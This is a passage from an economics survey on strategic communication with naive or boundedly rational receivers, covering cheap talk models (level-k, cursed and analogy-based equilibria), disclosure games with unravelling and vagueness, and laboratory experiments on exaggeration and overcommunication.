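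A few naive receivers can be enough for full revelation in the budget example, but in Crawford's game a few Mortals don't change anyone's expected payoff. An attacker has nothing she wants a Sophisticated defender to know, and if there are only a few Mortals, Sophisticated players can completely offset the Mortals' behaviour.

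## What if receivers are only partly naive?

Crawford's Believers and the naive receivers in the budget example believe whatever they hear. Most people are probably more careful. A car buyer will partly discount the seller's claims without working out an equilibrium. Economists have modelled such people in several ways, and how much a little scepticism helps depends on the model.

### Discounting by a fixed rule

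Kartik and colleagues define a partly naive receiver as one who responds to a message m with an estimate φ(m) of the state. The sender knows this rule, which can take almost any form as long as the estimate rises with the message and never exceeds it. For example, the receiver may subtract 2 from every figure or reduce it by a fifth. He suspects exaggeration but does not work out how the sender chooses her messages.

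Take the pool of offices again, with α = 1/4, b = 1 and no upper limit on claims. To raise average spending to x + 1, the adviser needs the naive offices to spend x + 4. In general, her message satisfies

φ(m) = x + b/α.

If the naive offices subtract 2 from the sender's figure, she says x + 6 when the right budget is x. If they take off a fifth, she says 12.5 when the right budget is 6, because four fifths of 12.5 is 10. Under either rule, naive offices spend 10 when the right budget is 6, just as they would if they believed her figure, and strategic offices still spend 6. The discount therefore changes only what she says. The same is true with a single receiver, since by choosing a message she chooses what he will spend if he is naive.

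Discounting does help if the sender doesn't expect it. If she thinks the naive offices are fully credulous, she says "10" in state 6, and an office that subtracts 2 spends 8.

Discounting also helps naive receivers when claims have an upper limit. On the scale from 0 to 10 with α = 1/2, the adviser reveals states below 7.6 if naive receivers are fully credulous. If they subtract 2 from her claim, she must overstate by 4 instead of 2, so she reaches the top of the scale sooner and reveals only states below 6. Above that she says "10", and both naive and strategic receivers spend 8. The naive receiver's expected squared error falls from 3.50 to 2.93, but the strategic receiver's rises from 0.12 to 0.53 because the adviser reveals fewer states.

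The size of the overstatement is not enough to determine how many receivers are naive, because the rule φ is so flexible. An adviser with a bias of 1 might overstate by 4 because a quarter of receivers are fully credulous, or because half are naive and subtract 2 from the message. Telling these cases apart requires data on what the naive receivers do, since they overspend by 4 in the first case and by 2 in the second.

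### Thinking a few steps ahead

Level-k models derive the receiver's discount from the sender's incentives. They start from a simple level-0 type, and each higher level responds optimally to a lower one. In Crawford's application to a biased sender, a level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes what he hears. A level-1 sender expects to be believed, so she says x + b, and a level-1 receiver expects this and subtracts b. A level-2 sender expects him to subtract b, so she says x + 2b, and a level-2 receiver subtracts 2b. In general, away from the ends of the scale, a level-k sender says x + kb and a level-k receiver responds to a message m by choosing m − kb.

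The same escalation never ends when every receiver is strategic, but level-k players stop after a few steps. Most of the evidence that people take only a few steps comes from games without communication. Crawford (2014), in *Behavioural Economics*, describes Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment, in which 15 to 18 people each chose a number from 0 to 100. In one version, the person closest to two thirds of the group's average won a prize. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses 0, but nobody did at first. Choices clustered near 33, 22 and 15, the numbers people would choose if they started from an average of 50 and took one, two or three steps.

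With b = 1, a level-2 adviser says x + 2, and so does the adviser in the fully revealing equilibrium when half of receivers are naive. The level-2 adviser is sure that the receiver will subtract 1 and give her exactly the spending she wants, while the equilibrium adviser is balancing two kinds of receiver. If only a quarter of receivers were naive, the equilibrium adviser would say x + 4. The level-2 adviser would still say x + 2, because the amount she adds to x depends only on her bias and how many steps of reasoning she takes.

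The models also differ on whether receivers who discount the message infer the state correctly. In the equilibrium, strategic receivers always do. In the level-k model, they do only if they have taken as many steps of reasoning as the sender. A level-1 receiver overspends by 1 with a level-2 sender, and a level-2 receiver underspends by 1 with a level-1 sender.

Level-k receivers need less information than the strategic receivers in the model of Kartik and colleagues. Crawford (2024), in *Strategic Thinking*, calls a decision rule self-informed if a player can work out what it recommends using only her own information. A level-2 receiver needs to know only the sender's bias, while the strategic receiver must also know what share of receivers the sender thinks are naive. Crawford adds that level-0 players need not exist, since they may be only the starting point for other people's reasoning.

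The predictions of a level-k model depend heavily on how level-0 players are assumed to behave. Level-k models usually assume that they choose at random, as in the explanation of Nagel's results. In the budget example, that assumption would make communication pointless, however many levels were added. If a level-0 adviser picked her messages at random, a level-1 decision maker would ignore them and spend 5. If a level-0 decision maker chose his spending at random, regardless of the message, a level-1 adviser would have no reason to prefer one message to another.

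Crawford argues that models of communication need a different anchor. He argues that when people hear a message, even from an enemy, they first try to understand its literal meaning and only then think about the speaker's incentives. Level-0 senders should therefore be truthful and level-0 receivers credulous, as in his 2003 model of lying about intentions. He bases this on intuition and what he calls limited evidence. It seems a reasonable description of how people process language, but the model's results depend mostly on the choice of anchor, so critics can fairly ask for independent evidence for it.

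### Reacting too little

Cursed equilibrium, which Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2005, describes a different mistake, in which people know how others behave on average but underestimate how much that behaviour depends on private information. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize, so bidders who don't allow for this pay too much.

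The original concept applies to games in which everyone moves at once. Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2025), in *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium*, extend it to games with several stages. A parameter χ between 0 and 1 measures how cursed the players are. After hearing a message, the receiver's belief is

χ × (his belief before the message) + (1 − χ) × (the correct inference).

If χ = 0, he is fully strategic. If χ = 1, he learns nothing from any message.

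Suppose the decision maker in the original example, with budgets from 0 to 10 and b = 1, has χ = 0.2. Before the message, he expects the right budget to be 5. He spends 1 if the message should convince him that the right budget is 0, and 9 if it should convince him that the right budget is 10. He reacts too little in both directions, whereas a credulous receiver errs in the direction of the sender's bias.

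A mild curse can improve communication. In state 0 the adviser wants spending of 1, and this decision maker would choose 1 even if she proved the state to him. She therefore has less reason to exaggerate in low states. An equilibrium with three intervals now exists, whereas at most two were possible with a strategic receiver. The cuts are at 1.25 and 3.75, and the decision maker spends 1.5, 3 and 6.5 in the three intervals. At the lower cut the adviser wants 2.25, halfway between 1.5 and 3, and at the upper cut she wants 4.75, halfway between 3 and 6.5. Relative to the strategic case, the decision maker's expected squared error falls from 3.08 to 2.43 and the adviser's expected loss from 4.08 to 3.43.

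With χ = 0.5, the decision maker uses the reports so little that his error is about 3.4 even in the most informative equilibrium. In other settings, even slight cursedness may do harm. In the 2023 working paper of the same title, Fong and colleagues study people who talk before contributing to a public good, and predict that communication becomes less effective as they become more cursed.

Cursed receivers also respond to repetition. *A Comparison of Cursed Sequential Equilibrium and Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) describes a broadcaster who always truthfully announces whether conditions are good or bad, which are equally likely beforehand. A strategic listener is certain after one announcement. A listener with χ = 0.5 who hears "good" thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that conditions are good, and an 87.5 per cent chance after hearing the same announcement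 again, although the repeat adds no information.

Cohen and Li model a different mistake in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022). Their players draw correct conclusions from what they have observed, but neglect how other people's unobserved or future actions depend on what has happened. So in the budget example, the decision maker interprets messages correctly, and the adviser is the cursed player because she fails to see that a different message would lead to different spending.

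If the adviser is fully cursed, she thinks her words have no effect, so she may as well tell the truth. If she is only partly cursed, she still ranks the messages exactly as a strategic adviser would, because the mistaken part of her expectations is the same for every message. Two models built on the same idea therefore differ in which player makes the mistake and whether it affects cheap talk at all.

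### Knowing only the average

In Philippe Jehiel's analogy-based expectation equilibrium, also from 2005, players group the situations in which an opponent acts and know only the opponent's average behaviour in each group. Ettinger and Jehiel (2010) use this approach in *A Theory of Deception* to explain how people with accurate information about an opponent can still be deceived. Their players adopt the simplest theory that fits what they know.

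To apply this to the budget problem, suppose half of all advisers are honest and always report the true state, and the other half have a bias of 1. Decision makers could tell the two kinds apart, but they know only how much advisers overstate on average. If biased advisers overstate by v, the average is v/2, and decision makers subtract that from every report. A biased adviser therefore chooses v = v/2 + 1, which gives v = 2. She says x + 2, the decision maker subtracts 1, and she gets the spending she wants. He overspends by 1 on a biased adviser's projects and underspends by 1 on an honest adviser's, so he is right on average.

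Away from the ends of the scale, biased advisers overstate by b divided by the share of honest advisers. This resembles b/α, with the share of honest advisers replacing the share of naive receivers. Inflation stays finite even though no receiver is naive, because the presence of honest advisers leads receivers to discount messages, on average, by less than biased advisers inflate them.

The same kind of reasoning lets a sender build trust and then betray it. Suppose half of senders are friends who always tell the truth. The others are enemies who tell the truth in four reports on minor matters and lie in the fifth, on an important one. A coarse receiver knows that enemies tell the truth 80 per cent of the time but does not know which report is the lie. After four true reports, he puts the chance that the sender is a friend at 71 per cent and expects the fifth report to be true with probability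 94 per cent. The correct probability is 50 per cent, because friends and enemies both tell the truth in the first four reports.

Ettinger and Jehiel connect this mistake to what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character and overlook their situation. The coarse receiver treats honesty as a fixed trait, although it depends on what is at stake. An earlier version, *Towards a theory of deception* (Jehiel and Ettinger, 2005), shows that deception and concern for reputation can arise this way even in zero-sum games, which offers another explanation of how declared enemies fool each other.

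Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) later tested the idea in the laboratory in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*. Malevolent senders told the truth until the key period and then lied about 25 per cent of the time. This strategy earned more than the others observed. Most receivers who had not yet caught the sender in a lie were no more cautious in the key period than before. The results fitted a model in which three quarters of subjects reason coarsely, but not the standard equilibrium.

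### When the sender is the one who understands coarsely

Hagenbach and Koessler (2019), in *Partial Language Competence*, apply Jehiel's approach to the messages themselves. A player who doesn't understand certain messages can still send or receive them, but knows only what they lead to or mean on average. In their example, a French tourist in China points at a menu he cannot read. If three quarters of the dishes the restaurant serves are rice and the rest noodles, he expects rice with probability three quarters whatever he points at.

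A receiver with this limitation behaves as if the language had fewer words. Suppose the decision maker understands only the phrase "small project" and treats all other messages alike. The adviser can then say "small project" when the right budget is below 3 and send any other message when it is above 3. The outcome is the two-interval equilibrium of the standard model. A decision maker who understands no messages learns nothing from the adviser.

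The results are more surprising when the limitation is the sender's. *Cheap Talk with Coarse Understanding* (Hagenbach and Koessler, 2020), the published version, concentrates on this case. In its main application, the sender understands only messages up to the true state, as a job candidate might understand technical jargon only up to her own level of skill.

In the budget example, the adviser then reports the exact budget when it is below 6 and says "6" when it is higher. The decision maker believes any figure below "6" and spends 8 after hearing "6". In state 4 the adviser wants spending of 5 and could get it by saying "5", but she doesn't know what "5" would lead to. She knows only that the decision maker's responses to higher messages range from just above 4 to 8, with an average of 7. She loses 1 by telling the truth and expects to lose about 6.1 by exaggerating. In state 6 she is indifferent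 between revealing the state, which leads to spending of 6, and saying "6" as she does in higher states, which leads to spending of 8.

The decision maker's expected squared error is only 0.53. He learns exactly as much as a strategic receiver does when a quarter of receivers are fully naive. Here, however, the adviser states low budgets correctly and does not systematically mislead anyone.

A coarse sender may still lie when she has little to lose. Hagenbach and Koessler consider senders who want the highest possible action in every state. They find equilibria in which senders below some threshold exaggerate at random, using messages they don't understand, while all those above it truthfully report that they have reached the threshold. Low-skilled candidates, for example, bluff because they would do even worse with the messages they understand.

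### A mistaken view of the world

Some recent work considers receivers who understand the sender's strategy but start from wrong beliefs about the world. Senkov and Kerman (2025), in *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, study a receiver who treats related facts as independent. Unlike the adviser in the budget example, their sender commits to a reporting rule before she learns the state.

In their example, a company asks a consultant whether to continue a project. The company cares only about profit and the consultant only about sustainability. The project is sustainable with probability 0.35, profitable with probability 0.30, and both with probability 0.15. A naive company multiplies the first two probabilities and puts the chance of both at 0.105, so it underestimates how often sustainable projects make money.

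To persuade the naive company, the consultant must make her recommendations more informative about profit. She recommends continuing an unsustainable but profitable project 72 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if the company's beliefs were correct. The naive company makes the right decision for itself 75.8 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent with correct beliefs. The consultant gets the decision she wants 89.2 per cent of the time instead of 95 per cent.

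Unlike fixed discounting, this mistake can protect the receiver, because the consultant cannot offset it with stronger words. The company knows her reporting rule and follows her recommendation only if it finds it convincing. But Senkov and Kerman prove that the receiver gains only if his mistake makes him underestimate how often his interests and the sender's agree. Otherwise, it may harm him.

### Telling the models apart

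The table shows what the models of biased advice predict when b = 1 and the right budget is 5. In the first two rows, claims have no upper limit.

| Model | Biased adviser says | Receivers spend | Are receivers right on average across states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive quarter subtracts 2 | "11" | 9 if naive, 5 if strategic | Naive ones overspend by 4 |
| Level-k, level-2 adviser | "7" | 7, 6 or 5 at levels 0, 1 and 2 | Only level-2 receivers |
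| Cursed receiver, χ = 0.2 | Any phrase that means "above 3.75" | 6.5 | Yes |
| Receiver who knows only the average overstatement, half of advisers honest | "7" | 6 | Yes, across both kinds of adviser |
| Sender who understands only messages up to the state | "5" | 5 | Yes |

An experimenter could separate some of these models by replacing the numbers with arbitrary symbols. Fixed discounting and level-k reasoning start from a message's literal meaning, so they make no prediction when messages have no literal meaning. Cursed receivers respond only to how the sender uses a message, so the upside-down code would work as well for them as plain language. For the same reason, cursedness cannot explain why senders tend to overstate rather than understate.

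Experience should matter too. Crawford intends level-k models for first encounters, before people have had a chance to learn. Hagenbach and Koessler suggest that coarse expectations could persist after long experience if people receive only aggregated feedback about how others behaved. If so, showing decision makers each adviser's record separately should remove the mistake in the example with honest and biased advisers. It would also change what level-k players do, but only because it would give them better information than introspection provides.

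All these models leave some choices to the researcher. In cursed equilibrium, the main choice is the value of χ, once the researcher has decided which player is cursed. In level-k models, the researcher chooses the anchor and the number of steps. Crawford defends level-k models by their predictive record, estimating in his 2014 lectures that they predict at least half of the deviations from equilibrium in most of the games without communication that researchers have studied, and that the remaining deviations show little pattern.

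Coarse models allow the widest range of outcomes. Hagenbach and Koessler prove that varying which messages each player understands can produce any outcome in which the receiver responds optimally to some information about the state. In the budget example, that includes everything from babbling to full revelation. The main remaining restriction is that average spending must equal the average right budget, so in these models the sender cannot mislead the receiver in one direction on average.

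According to *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2020), researchers usually choose the categories themselves and attribute them to limited feedback or attention. The paper argues that coarse thinking might survive evolution because in some games it helps players sustain cooperation, and coarse and rational players can coexist with equal success. But cooperation in those games is a poor guide to how an investor groups analysts' reports. Models of biased advice need evidence about what receivers actually see to support their categories.

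## What if the sender can withhold or blur the truth but not lie?

So far the adviser has been free to say anything, but many real speakers can't risk a lie. A company that publishes false accounts may face prosecution, and a buyer can test a false claim about a product. Such speakers can still keep quiet or say something true but vague. For example, a college that ranks tenth can call itself a "top 10 college". Economists study these situations as disclosure games, in which every statement must be true but the sender decides how much to say.

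The central result, called unravelling, is that a sender who wants to look as good as possible ends up revealing everything if the receiver is strategic and knows that the sender has the information. Milgrom (1981) proved this for a salesman and a buyer in *Good News and Bad News*, and credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

### Why silence gives the sender away

In a modified version of the budget example, the right budget is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 million, and the adviser always wants as much spending as possible. With cheap talk, a strategic decision maker would learn nothing. Here, the adviser can only prove the exact figure or stay silent.

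If the adviser were silent in every state, the decision maker would spend the average, 2.5. In state 5 she would do better to prove the figure. But then silence means that the right budget is between 0 and 4, so he spends 2 when he hears nothing. In state 4 she therefore speaks too, which lowers his spending after silence to 1.5. The same reasoning leads her to speak in state 3, then in states 2 and 1. Only in state 0 does she have nothing to gain by speaking, so he infers from silence that the right budget is zero.

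Milgrom's proof doesn't need these steps. The adviser can always prove the truth, so whatever she does in equilibrium must get her at least as much spending as proof would. A strategic receiver therefore never spends less than the right amount. Since he is also right on average, he never spends more either. The same proof covers vague statements. It assumes that the receiver responds to evidence, which rules out an equilibrium in which he ignores even exact proof.

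Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism" because the buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable. This attitude can work even when the buyer has limited attention. If he can take in only a few facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he heard. But the buyer must be able to tell that the salesman is holding something back. If the salesman might not know a fact, silence is weaker evidence that the fact is unfavourable.

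### Receivers who take silence at face value

Unravelling also requires receivers to read incomplete disclosure sceptically, as Hagenbach and Saucet point out. A naive receiver in a disclosure game correctly believes what the sender tells him but ignores why the sender chose to disclose only that. If the sender says nothing, the receiver spends the average of all possible budgets, much as a fully cursed receiver would.

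Return to budgets spread evenly from 0 to 10, with a single receiver who is naive with probability α. The adviser still wants as much spending as possible, and must prove the exact figure or stay silent. She stays silent below some cut-off c. A strategic receiver who hears nothing spends c/2, and a naive one spends 5. At the cut-off, silence must lead to the same expected spending as proof, so

c = 5α + (1 − α)c/2, or c = 10α/(1 + α).

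*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2018) gives this formula for a scale from 0 to 1 and traces the result to Eyster and Rabin. With α = 1/2, the cut-off is 3.33. When the adviser is silent, a strategic receiver spends 1.67 and a naive one spends 5, for an average of 3.33. The adviser therefore keeps quiet in state 3 but speaks in state 4. Unravelling still occurs in high states but stops at the cut-off.

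The cut-off falls smoothly to zero as naive receivers become rare. When one receiver in ten is naive, the adviser hides only budgets below 0.91. Even when every receiver is naive, she hides only budgets below 5, because she does better by revealing a higher budget than by letting receivers assume the average.

The original adviser, who wants only 1 million more than the right amount, is far more forthcoming. When the right budget is 1, she wants spending of 2 and would rather prove the figure than have a naive receiver spend 5. Proof always gives her a loss of 1, so with squared losses she stays silent only if

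(1 − α)(s − x − 1)² + α(5 − x − 1)² < 1,

where s is what a strategic receiver spends after silence. If at most half of receivers are naive, this never happens in equilibrium and she reveals every state. If three quarters are naive, she is silent when the right budget is between 2.85 and 4.48, and open about both lower and higher budgets.

### True but vague

A sender who cannot lie may still name any range that contains the truth. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) analysed this case in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. An adviser who wants as much spending as possible gives the right budget as the minimum, so if the right budget is 4, she says "at least 4". A strategic receiver knows that she would have named a higher minimum if she could, so he spends 4. A naive receiver treats every budget from 4 to the maximum of 10 as equally likely and spends the average, 7.

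Strategic receivers learn the state exactly, whatever the share of naive receivers. If the adviser reported the same range in several states, she would gain in the highest of those states by dropping the lower ones from the range, because both strategic and naive receivers would then spend more.

Naive receivers do not benefit from these statements. Their squared error averages 8.33, the same as if they ignored the adviser and always spent 5. They learn that low budgets are impossible, but they also overspend as a result, which cancels out the benefit.

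The original adviser would be vague in a more limited way. In state 4 she would say "between 4 and 6", so that a naive receiver spends 5, the amount she wants. Naive receivers then overspend by 1 in most states, whereas they overspent by 2 when she could lie and half of receivers were naive.

A regulator could ban vagueness and let senders choose only between the exact truth and silence. The table compares outcomes with and without the ban for an adviser who wants as much spending as possible, using the formulas from the 2018 version of *Spin Doctors*. The error columns give expected squared errors.

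| Naive share α | Silent below (exact or silent) | Naive receiver's error (exact or silent) | Strategic receiver's error (exact or silent) | Average error (exact or silent) | Average error (vagueness allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 4.29 | 4.15 | 0.66 | 3.28 | 6.25 |
| 1/2 | 3.33 | 4.01 | 0.31 | 2.16 | 4.17 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 3.27 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 2.08 |
| 1/10 | 0.91 | 1.88 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.83 |

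The ban helps naive receivers and slightly hurts strategic ones, who can no longer tell apart the states in which the adviser stays silent. When most receivers are strategic, the adviser is rarely silent, so the strategic receivers lose almost nothing. Deversi and colleagues prove that when all states are equally likely, the ban reduces the average error whatever the share of naive receivers. They also simulated 2,250 combinations of naive shares and uneven distributions of states, and the ban reduced the average error in all but 24. The exceptions arose when states near the top of the scale were very likely, and the harm was small.

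The ban on vagueness hurts the sender on average but helps her in the lowest states. With α = 1/2 and a right budget of zero, she can expect spending of 3.33 if she stays silent, because even a strategic receiver thinks the right budget may be as high as 3.33. If vagueness were allowed, a strategic receiver would infer that the right budget is zero and spend nothing, so expected spending would be 2.5.

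### When a rival can speak too

A second sender may also protect naive receivers. Milgrom and Roberts examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a decision maker who is both sophisticated and well informed may not need competition, and that competition is generally not enough for one who lacks either quality. But competition can make up for a lack of sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

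In a version of the budget example with two senders, a critic also knows the right budget and wants as little spending as possible. When the right budget is 4, the adviser says "at least 4" and the critic says "at most 4". A naive decision maker who takes both statements at face value spends exactly 4. If each sender had to give the exact figure or say nothing, the adviser would say nothing when the right budget is 4, hoping for spending of 5, and the critic would prove the true figure.

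A second adviser who also wanted more spending would not help, because she would say "at least 4" too. The remedy therefore needs a well-informed opponent with access to the evidence. Court cases usually have such an opponent, but someone choosing a pension may hear only from people who want to sell them one.

### Experiments on silence and vagueness

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which senders could reveal private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers' stated beliefs showed that many were not sceptical enough about silence, so their mistakes came at least partly from their beliefs and not only from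 how they chose an action.

This held when receivers did not get repeated feedback. Some earlier experiments found complete unravelling after enough repetition, but they used auctions with several receivers, so something other than repetition may explain the result.

Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, compared silence with vagueness. They assigned 158 people in Munich to be senders or receivers and had them play 15 rounds with changing partners. In each round the sender saw a whole number from 0 to 5, each equally likely. Receivers were rewarded for guessing it accurately, and senders for high guesses. In the precise treatment, modelled on the experiment by Jin and colleagues, senders could disclose only the exact number or nothing. In the flexible treatment they could disclose any range that contained it. Everyone learned the true number and the guess after each round.

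Senders mostly behaved as the theory predicts. In the flexible treatment, where they could be vague, the most common message for each number from 2 to 5 was a range from that number up to 5. Senders with a 1 said nothing more often than they sent the predicted message, "1 to 5". In the precise treatment, where they couldn't be vague, senders almost never disclosed a 0 or 1, disclosed a 2 about 40 per cent of the time, and disclosed higher numbers more than 80 per cent of the time. Overall, senders disclosed something in 75 per cent of rounds in the flexible treatment and 51.5 per cent in the precise treatment.

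Receivers fell into two groups. After a vague message or silence in the flexible treatment, guesses clustered at the bottom of the possible range, as expected of strategic receivers, and at its midpoint, as expected of naive ones. The average guess was 25 per cent of the way up the range, while the true number averaged only 13 per cent. After silence in the precise treatment, the average guess was 33 per cent of the way up the whole scale, and the true number averaged 25 per cent. Deversi and colleagues classed 43 per cent of receivers as naive, but their standard was loose. A receiver counted as naive if he guessed the midpoint in at least 15 per cent of the rounds in which he did not see an exact number.

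With that share of naive receivers, the model predicts that senders stay silent in states 0 and 1 and disclose from 2 upwards. Senders moved towards this pattern. In the precise treatment, those with a 2 disclosed it 21 per cent of the time in the first five rounds and 67 per cent in the last five. Receivers became more sceptical in both treatments, but still guessed too high in the last five rounds.

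The precise rule clearly helped naive receivers, whose guesses were on average 0.25 closer to the truth than in the flexible treatment. Strategic receivers' guesses were 0.14 further from the truth, a difference that could be due to chance.

The evidence that precision helps receivers overall is weaker. Across all rounds, the average mistake was 0.06 smaller in the precise treatment, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap grows to 0.16 and becomes significant in the 70 per cent of rounds in which the sender followed the theory, but the researchers chose that restriction after seeing the data. The overall gap is small largely because of 12 rounds in which a sender with a 5 said nothing, 11 of them in the precise treatment. The researchers argue, plausibly, that professional marketers and lawyers would not make such a mistake, but this means the overall benefit depends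 on skilled senders.

### When the receiver can check only part of the message

Real messages often mix evidence with unsupported claims. A job candidate may be able to demonstrate one skill in an interview but only talk about the others. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) tested a game of this kind, based on models by Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein. The sender has two scores from 1 to 9 and always wants to be accepted, but the receiver wants to accept her only if the scores total at least 11. She makes a claim about both scores, and he sees only one of them.

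Unravelling fails here because the sender cannot prove everything. A sender with scores of 9 and 2 deserves acceptance and one with scores of 9 and 1 doesn't, but both can show the 9 and claim anything about the other score.

In the receiver's best equilibrium, he accepts exactly those senders with at least one score of 7 or more. He decides wrongly in 15 of the 81 possible cases, accepting 12 senders he should reject and rejecting 3 he should accept. If he rejected everyone, he would be wrong in 36 cases.

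Burdea and colleagues ran one version in which the sender chose which score to reveal and another in which the receiver chose. When senders chose, they typically revealed the stronger score and exaggerated the weaker one. When receivers chose, senders exaggerated in the same way, but receivers checked less systematically and saw the stronger score less often. Receivers earned about the same in both versions, and less than in their best equilibrium. Some senders admitted that their scores were too low, although they had nothing to gain by it. Receivers would therefore have earned the most by using these admissions in a way that liars could not easily exploit.

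### Why naivety has opposite effects

The table shows a strategic receiver's expected squared error when the original adviser can say anything, and when she must prove the exact budget or stay silent. The adviser's bias is 1, and budgets range from 0 to 10.

| Naive share α | She can say anything | She must be exact or silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.08 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
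| Almost 1 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

When she can lie, naive receivers make her more informative, because the risk that they will overspend limits how far she exaggerates.

When the adviser can't lie, her evidence distinguishes the states, and a strategic audience would get her to disclose all of it. Naive receivers can only give her a reason to withhold some of it. In state 4, for example, the right budget is 4 but she wants spending of 5, and a naive receiver will spend 5 if she says nothing. If almost everyone is naive, she stays silent whenever the right budget is between 3 and 5. An adviser free to lie would say "5" in state 4, and the few strategic receivers would subtract 1 and learn the truth.

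## Do people in experiments send and read messages as these models say?

In a laboratory, economists can set the sender's bias and see both the state and the message, so they can measure exaggeration directly. They have tested the Crawford–Sobel model this way since the 1990s and have repeatedly found overcommunication, meaning that messages carry more information than the most informative equilibrium allows and receivers rely on them more than it predicts.

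### The first tests

Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji ran the first direct test in 1995. *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) describes the design. The state was one of four numbers, and the receiver chose one of four actions. The sender could name a single number or a run of neighbouring ones. Four senders and four receivers played twelve rounds, keeping their roles but changing partners. Actions matched the state better and receivers earned more when the bias was smaller, as the theory predicts, but no equilibrium fitted people's behaviour when the bias was larger.

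*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) points out a weakness in this game. A receiver who learned nothing was indifferent between actions 2 and 3. If he broke the tie by following the message, half of the babbling outcomes looked exactly like full communication.

In their own game, published in 2006, the state is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, each equally likely. The sender names one of these numbers, or chooses a set of them and lets the computer pick one at random. The receiver then chooses a whole number from 1 to 9. He earns 110 points if it matches the state, and less the further it is from the state. She earns most if his number exceeds the state by the bias, which is 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4.

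The three main sessions had 28, 32 and 32 participants, mostly undergraduates in Los Angeles. The computer assigned roles at random in each round, and no two people played each other twice. After each round both players saw the true state.

With a bias of 0.5, full revelation is an equilibrium, because the states are 2 apart and even the smallest lie would make the receiver overshoot the action the sender wants. With a bias of 4, babbling is the only equilibrium. The table compares the correlations in the most informative equilibrium with those in the data. A correlation of 1 means two numbers move together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

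| Bias | Rounds observed | State and message (predicted, actual) | Message and action (predicted, actual) | State and action (predicted, actual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 70 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 390 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | 580 | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.54 | 0, 0.21 |

All three correlations fall as the bias rises, which confirms Crawford and Sobel's central prediction. But at a bias of 4, both sides depart clearly from equilibrium, in which the senders' messages carry no information and the receiver chooses 5 whatever he hears.

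The evidence of overcommunication is less clear at biases of 1.2 and 2. The predictions assume that a sender who groups several states together picks one of their numbers at random. If she used one fixed number for each group, the predicted correlation between state and message would be 0.87 and 0.71, close to the observed 0.90 and 0.73. Actions also followed the state slightly less closely than the equilibrium allows, probably because receivers interpreted the same message differently. The best evidence of overcommunication therefore comes from games in which the theory predicts no communication at all.

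### Inflated messages

The models with naive receivers predict that senders overstate the state and that their messages cluster at the top of the scale. Cai and Wang's data for a bias of 4 show both patterns.

| State | Sender told the truth | Sender overstated the state | Sender said "9" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 83% | 22% |
| 3 | 17% | 80% | 48% |
| 5 | 19% | 74% | 61% |
| 7 | 12% | 73% | 73% |
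| 9 | 83% | – | 83% |

In the four states below 9, 78 per cent of messages were too high and 6 per cent were too low. Babbling does not explain this imbalance. Senders said "9" in 332 of 580 rounds (57 per cent), although the state was 9 in only a fifth of them.

*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reports an experiment that tested whether these patterns came from limiting senders to numbers. Overcommunication and exaggeration both persisted when senders could write in their own words, and free text benefited senders more than receivers.

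### Do receivers believe too much?

A receiver can rely on messages more than equilibrium predicts without being naive. If senders are more informative than the theory predicts, a strategic receiver should also rely on their messages more. The better test of naivety is whether he allows enough for how much senders actually exaggerate.

In Cai and Wang's experiment, receivers' actions were too high on average when the bias was 4. The state averaged 4.95, while actions averaged 5.59. After the message "5", the average state was 3.3 and the average action was 4.3. After "9", the averages were 6.0 and 6.6. Strategic receivers would be right on average, and random mistakes would pull the average action towards 5, the middle of the scale. An average well above 5 therefore suggests that some receivers took inflated messages too literally.

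Receivers lost money by trusting senders. They earned 65.8 points per round, compared with 71.6 in the babbling equilibrium, while senders earned 36.9 instead of 29.5. A receiver could have earned 71.6 by choosing 5 every time.

Cai and Wang also checked whether receivers were deferring to the sender as an expert. They ran a separate session with 48 people in which the sender's information was reliable only 90 per cent of the time, and everyone knew this. Receivers still relied on her messages. At a bias of 4, the correlation between message and action was 0.46, not far below the 0.54 in the main sessions.

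Two other experiments found that trusting messages cost receivers money. In a 1999 study by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, summarised by Blume, Lai and Lim, sellers described an asset of low, medium or high quality to buyers. In theory, buyers should have been so suspicious that trade collapsed. Instead, they often believed exaggerated descriptions and bid more than the asset was worth.

In *Why Lying Pays*, Kawagoe and Takizawa (2005) used a simpler game at two Japanese universities. The sender was equally likely to be type A or type B, and a type B sender did better if the receiver believed she was type A. Type B senders claimed to be type A in 54 of 78 rounds. About a third of the receivers who heard "I am type A" chose the action that was best only if the claim was true. Given how often senders lied, that action earned 2.6 points on average, compared with 3 for a safe alternative.

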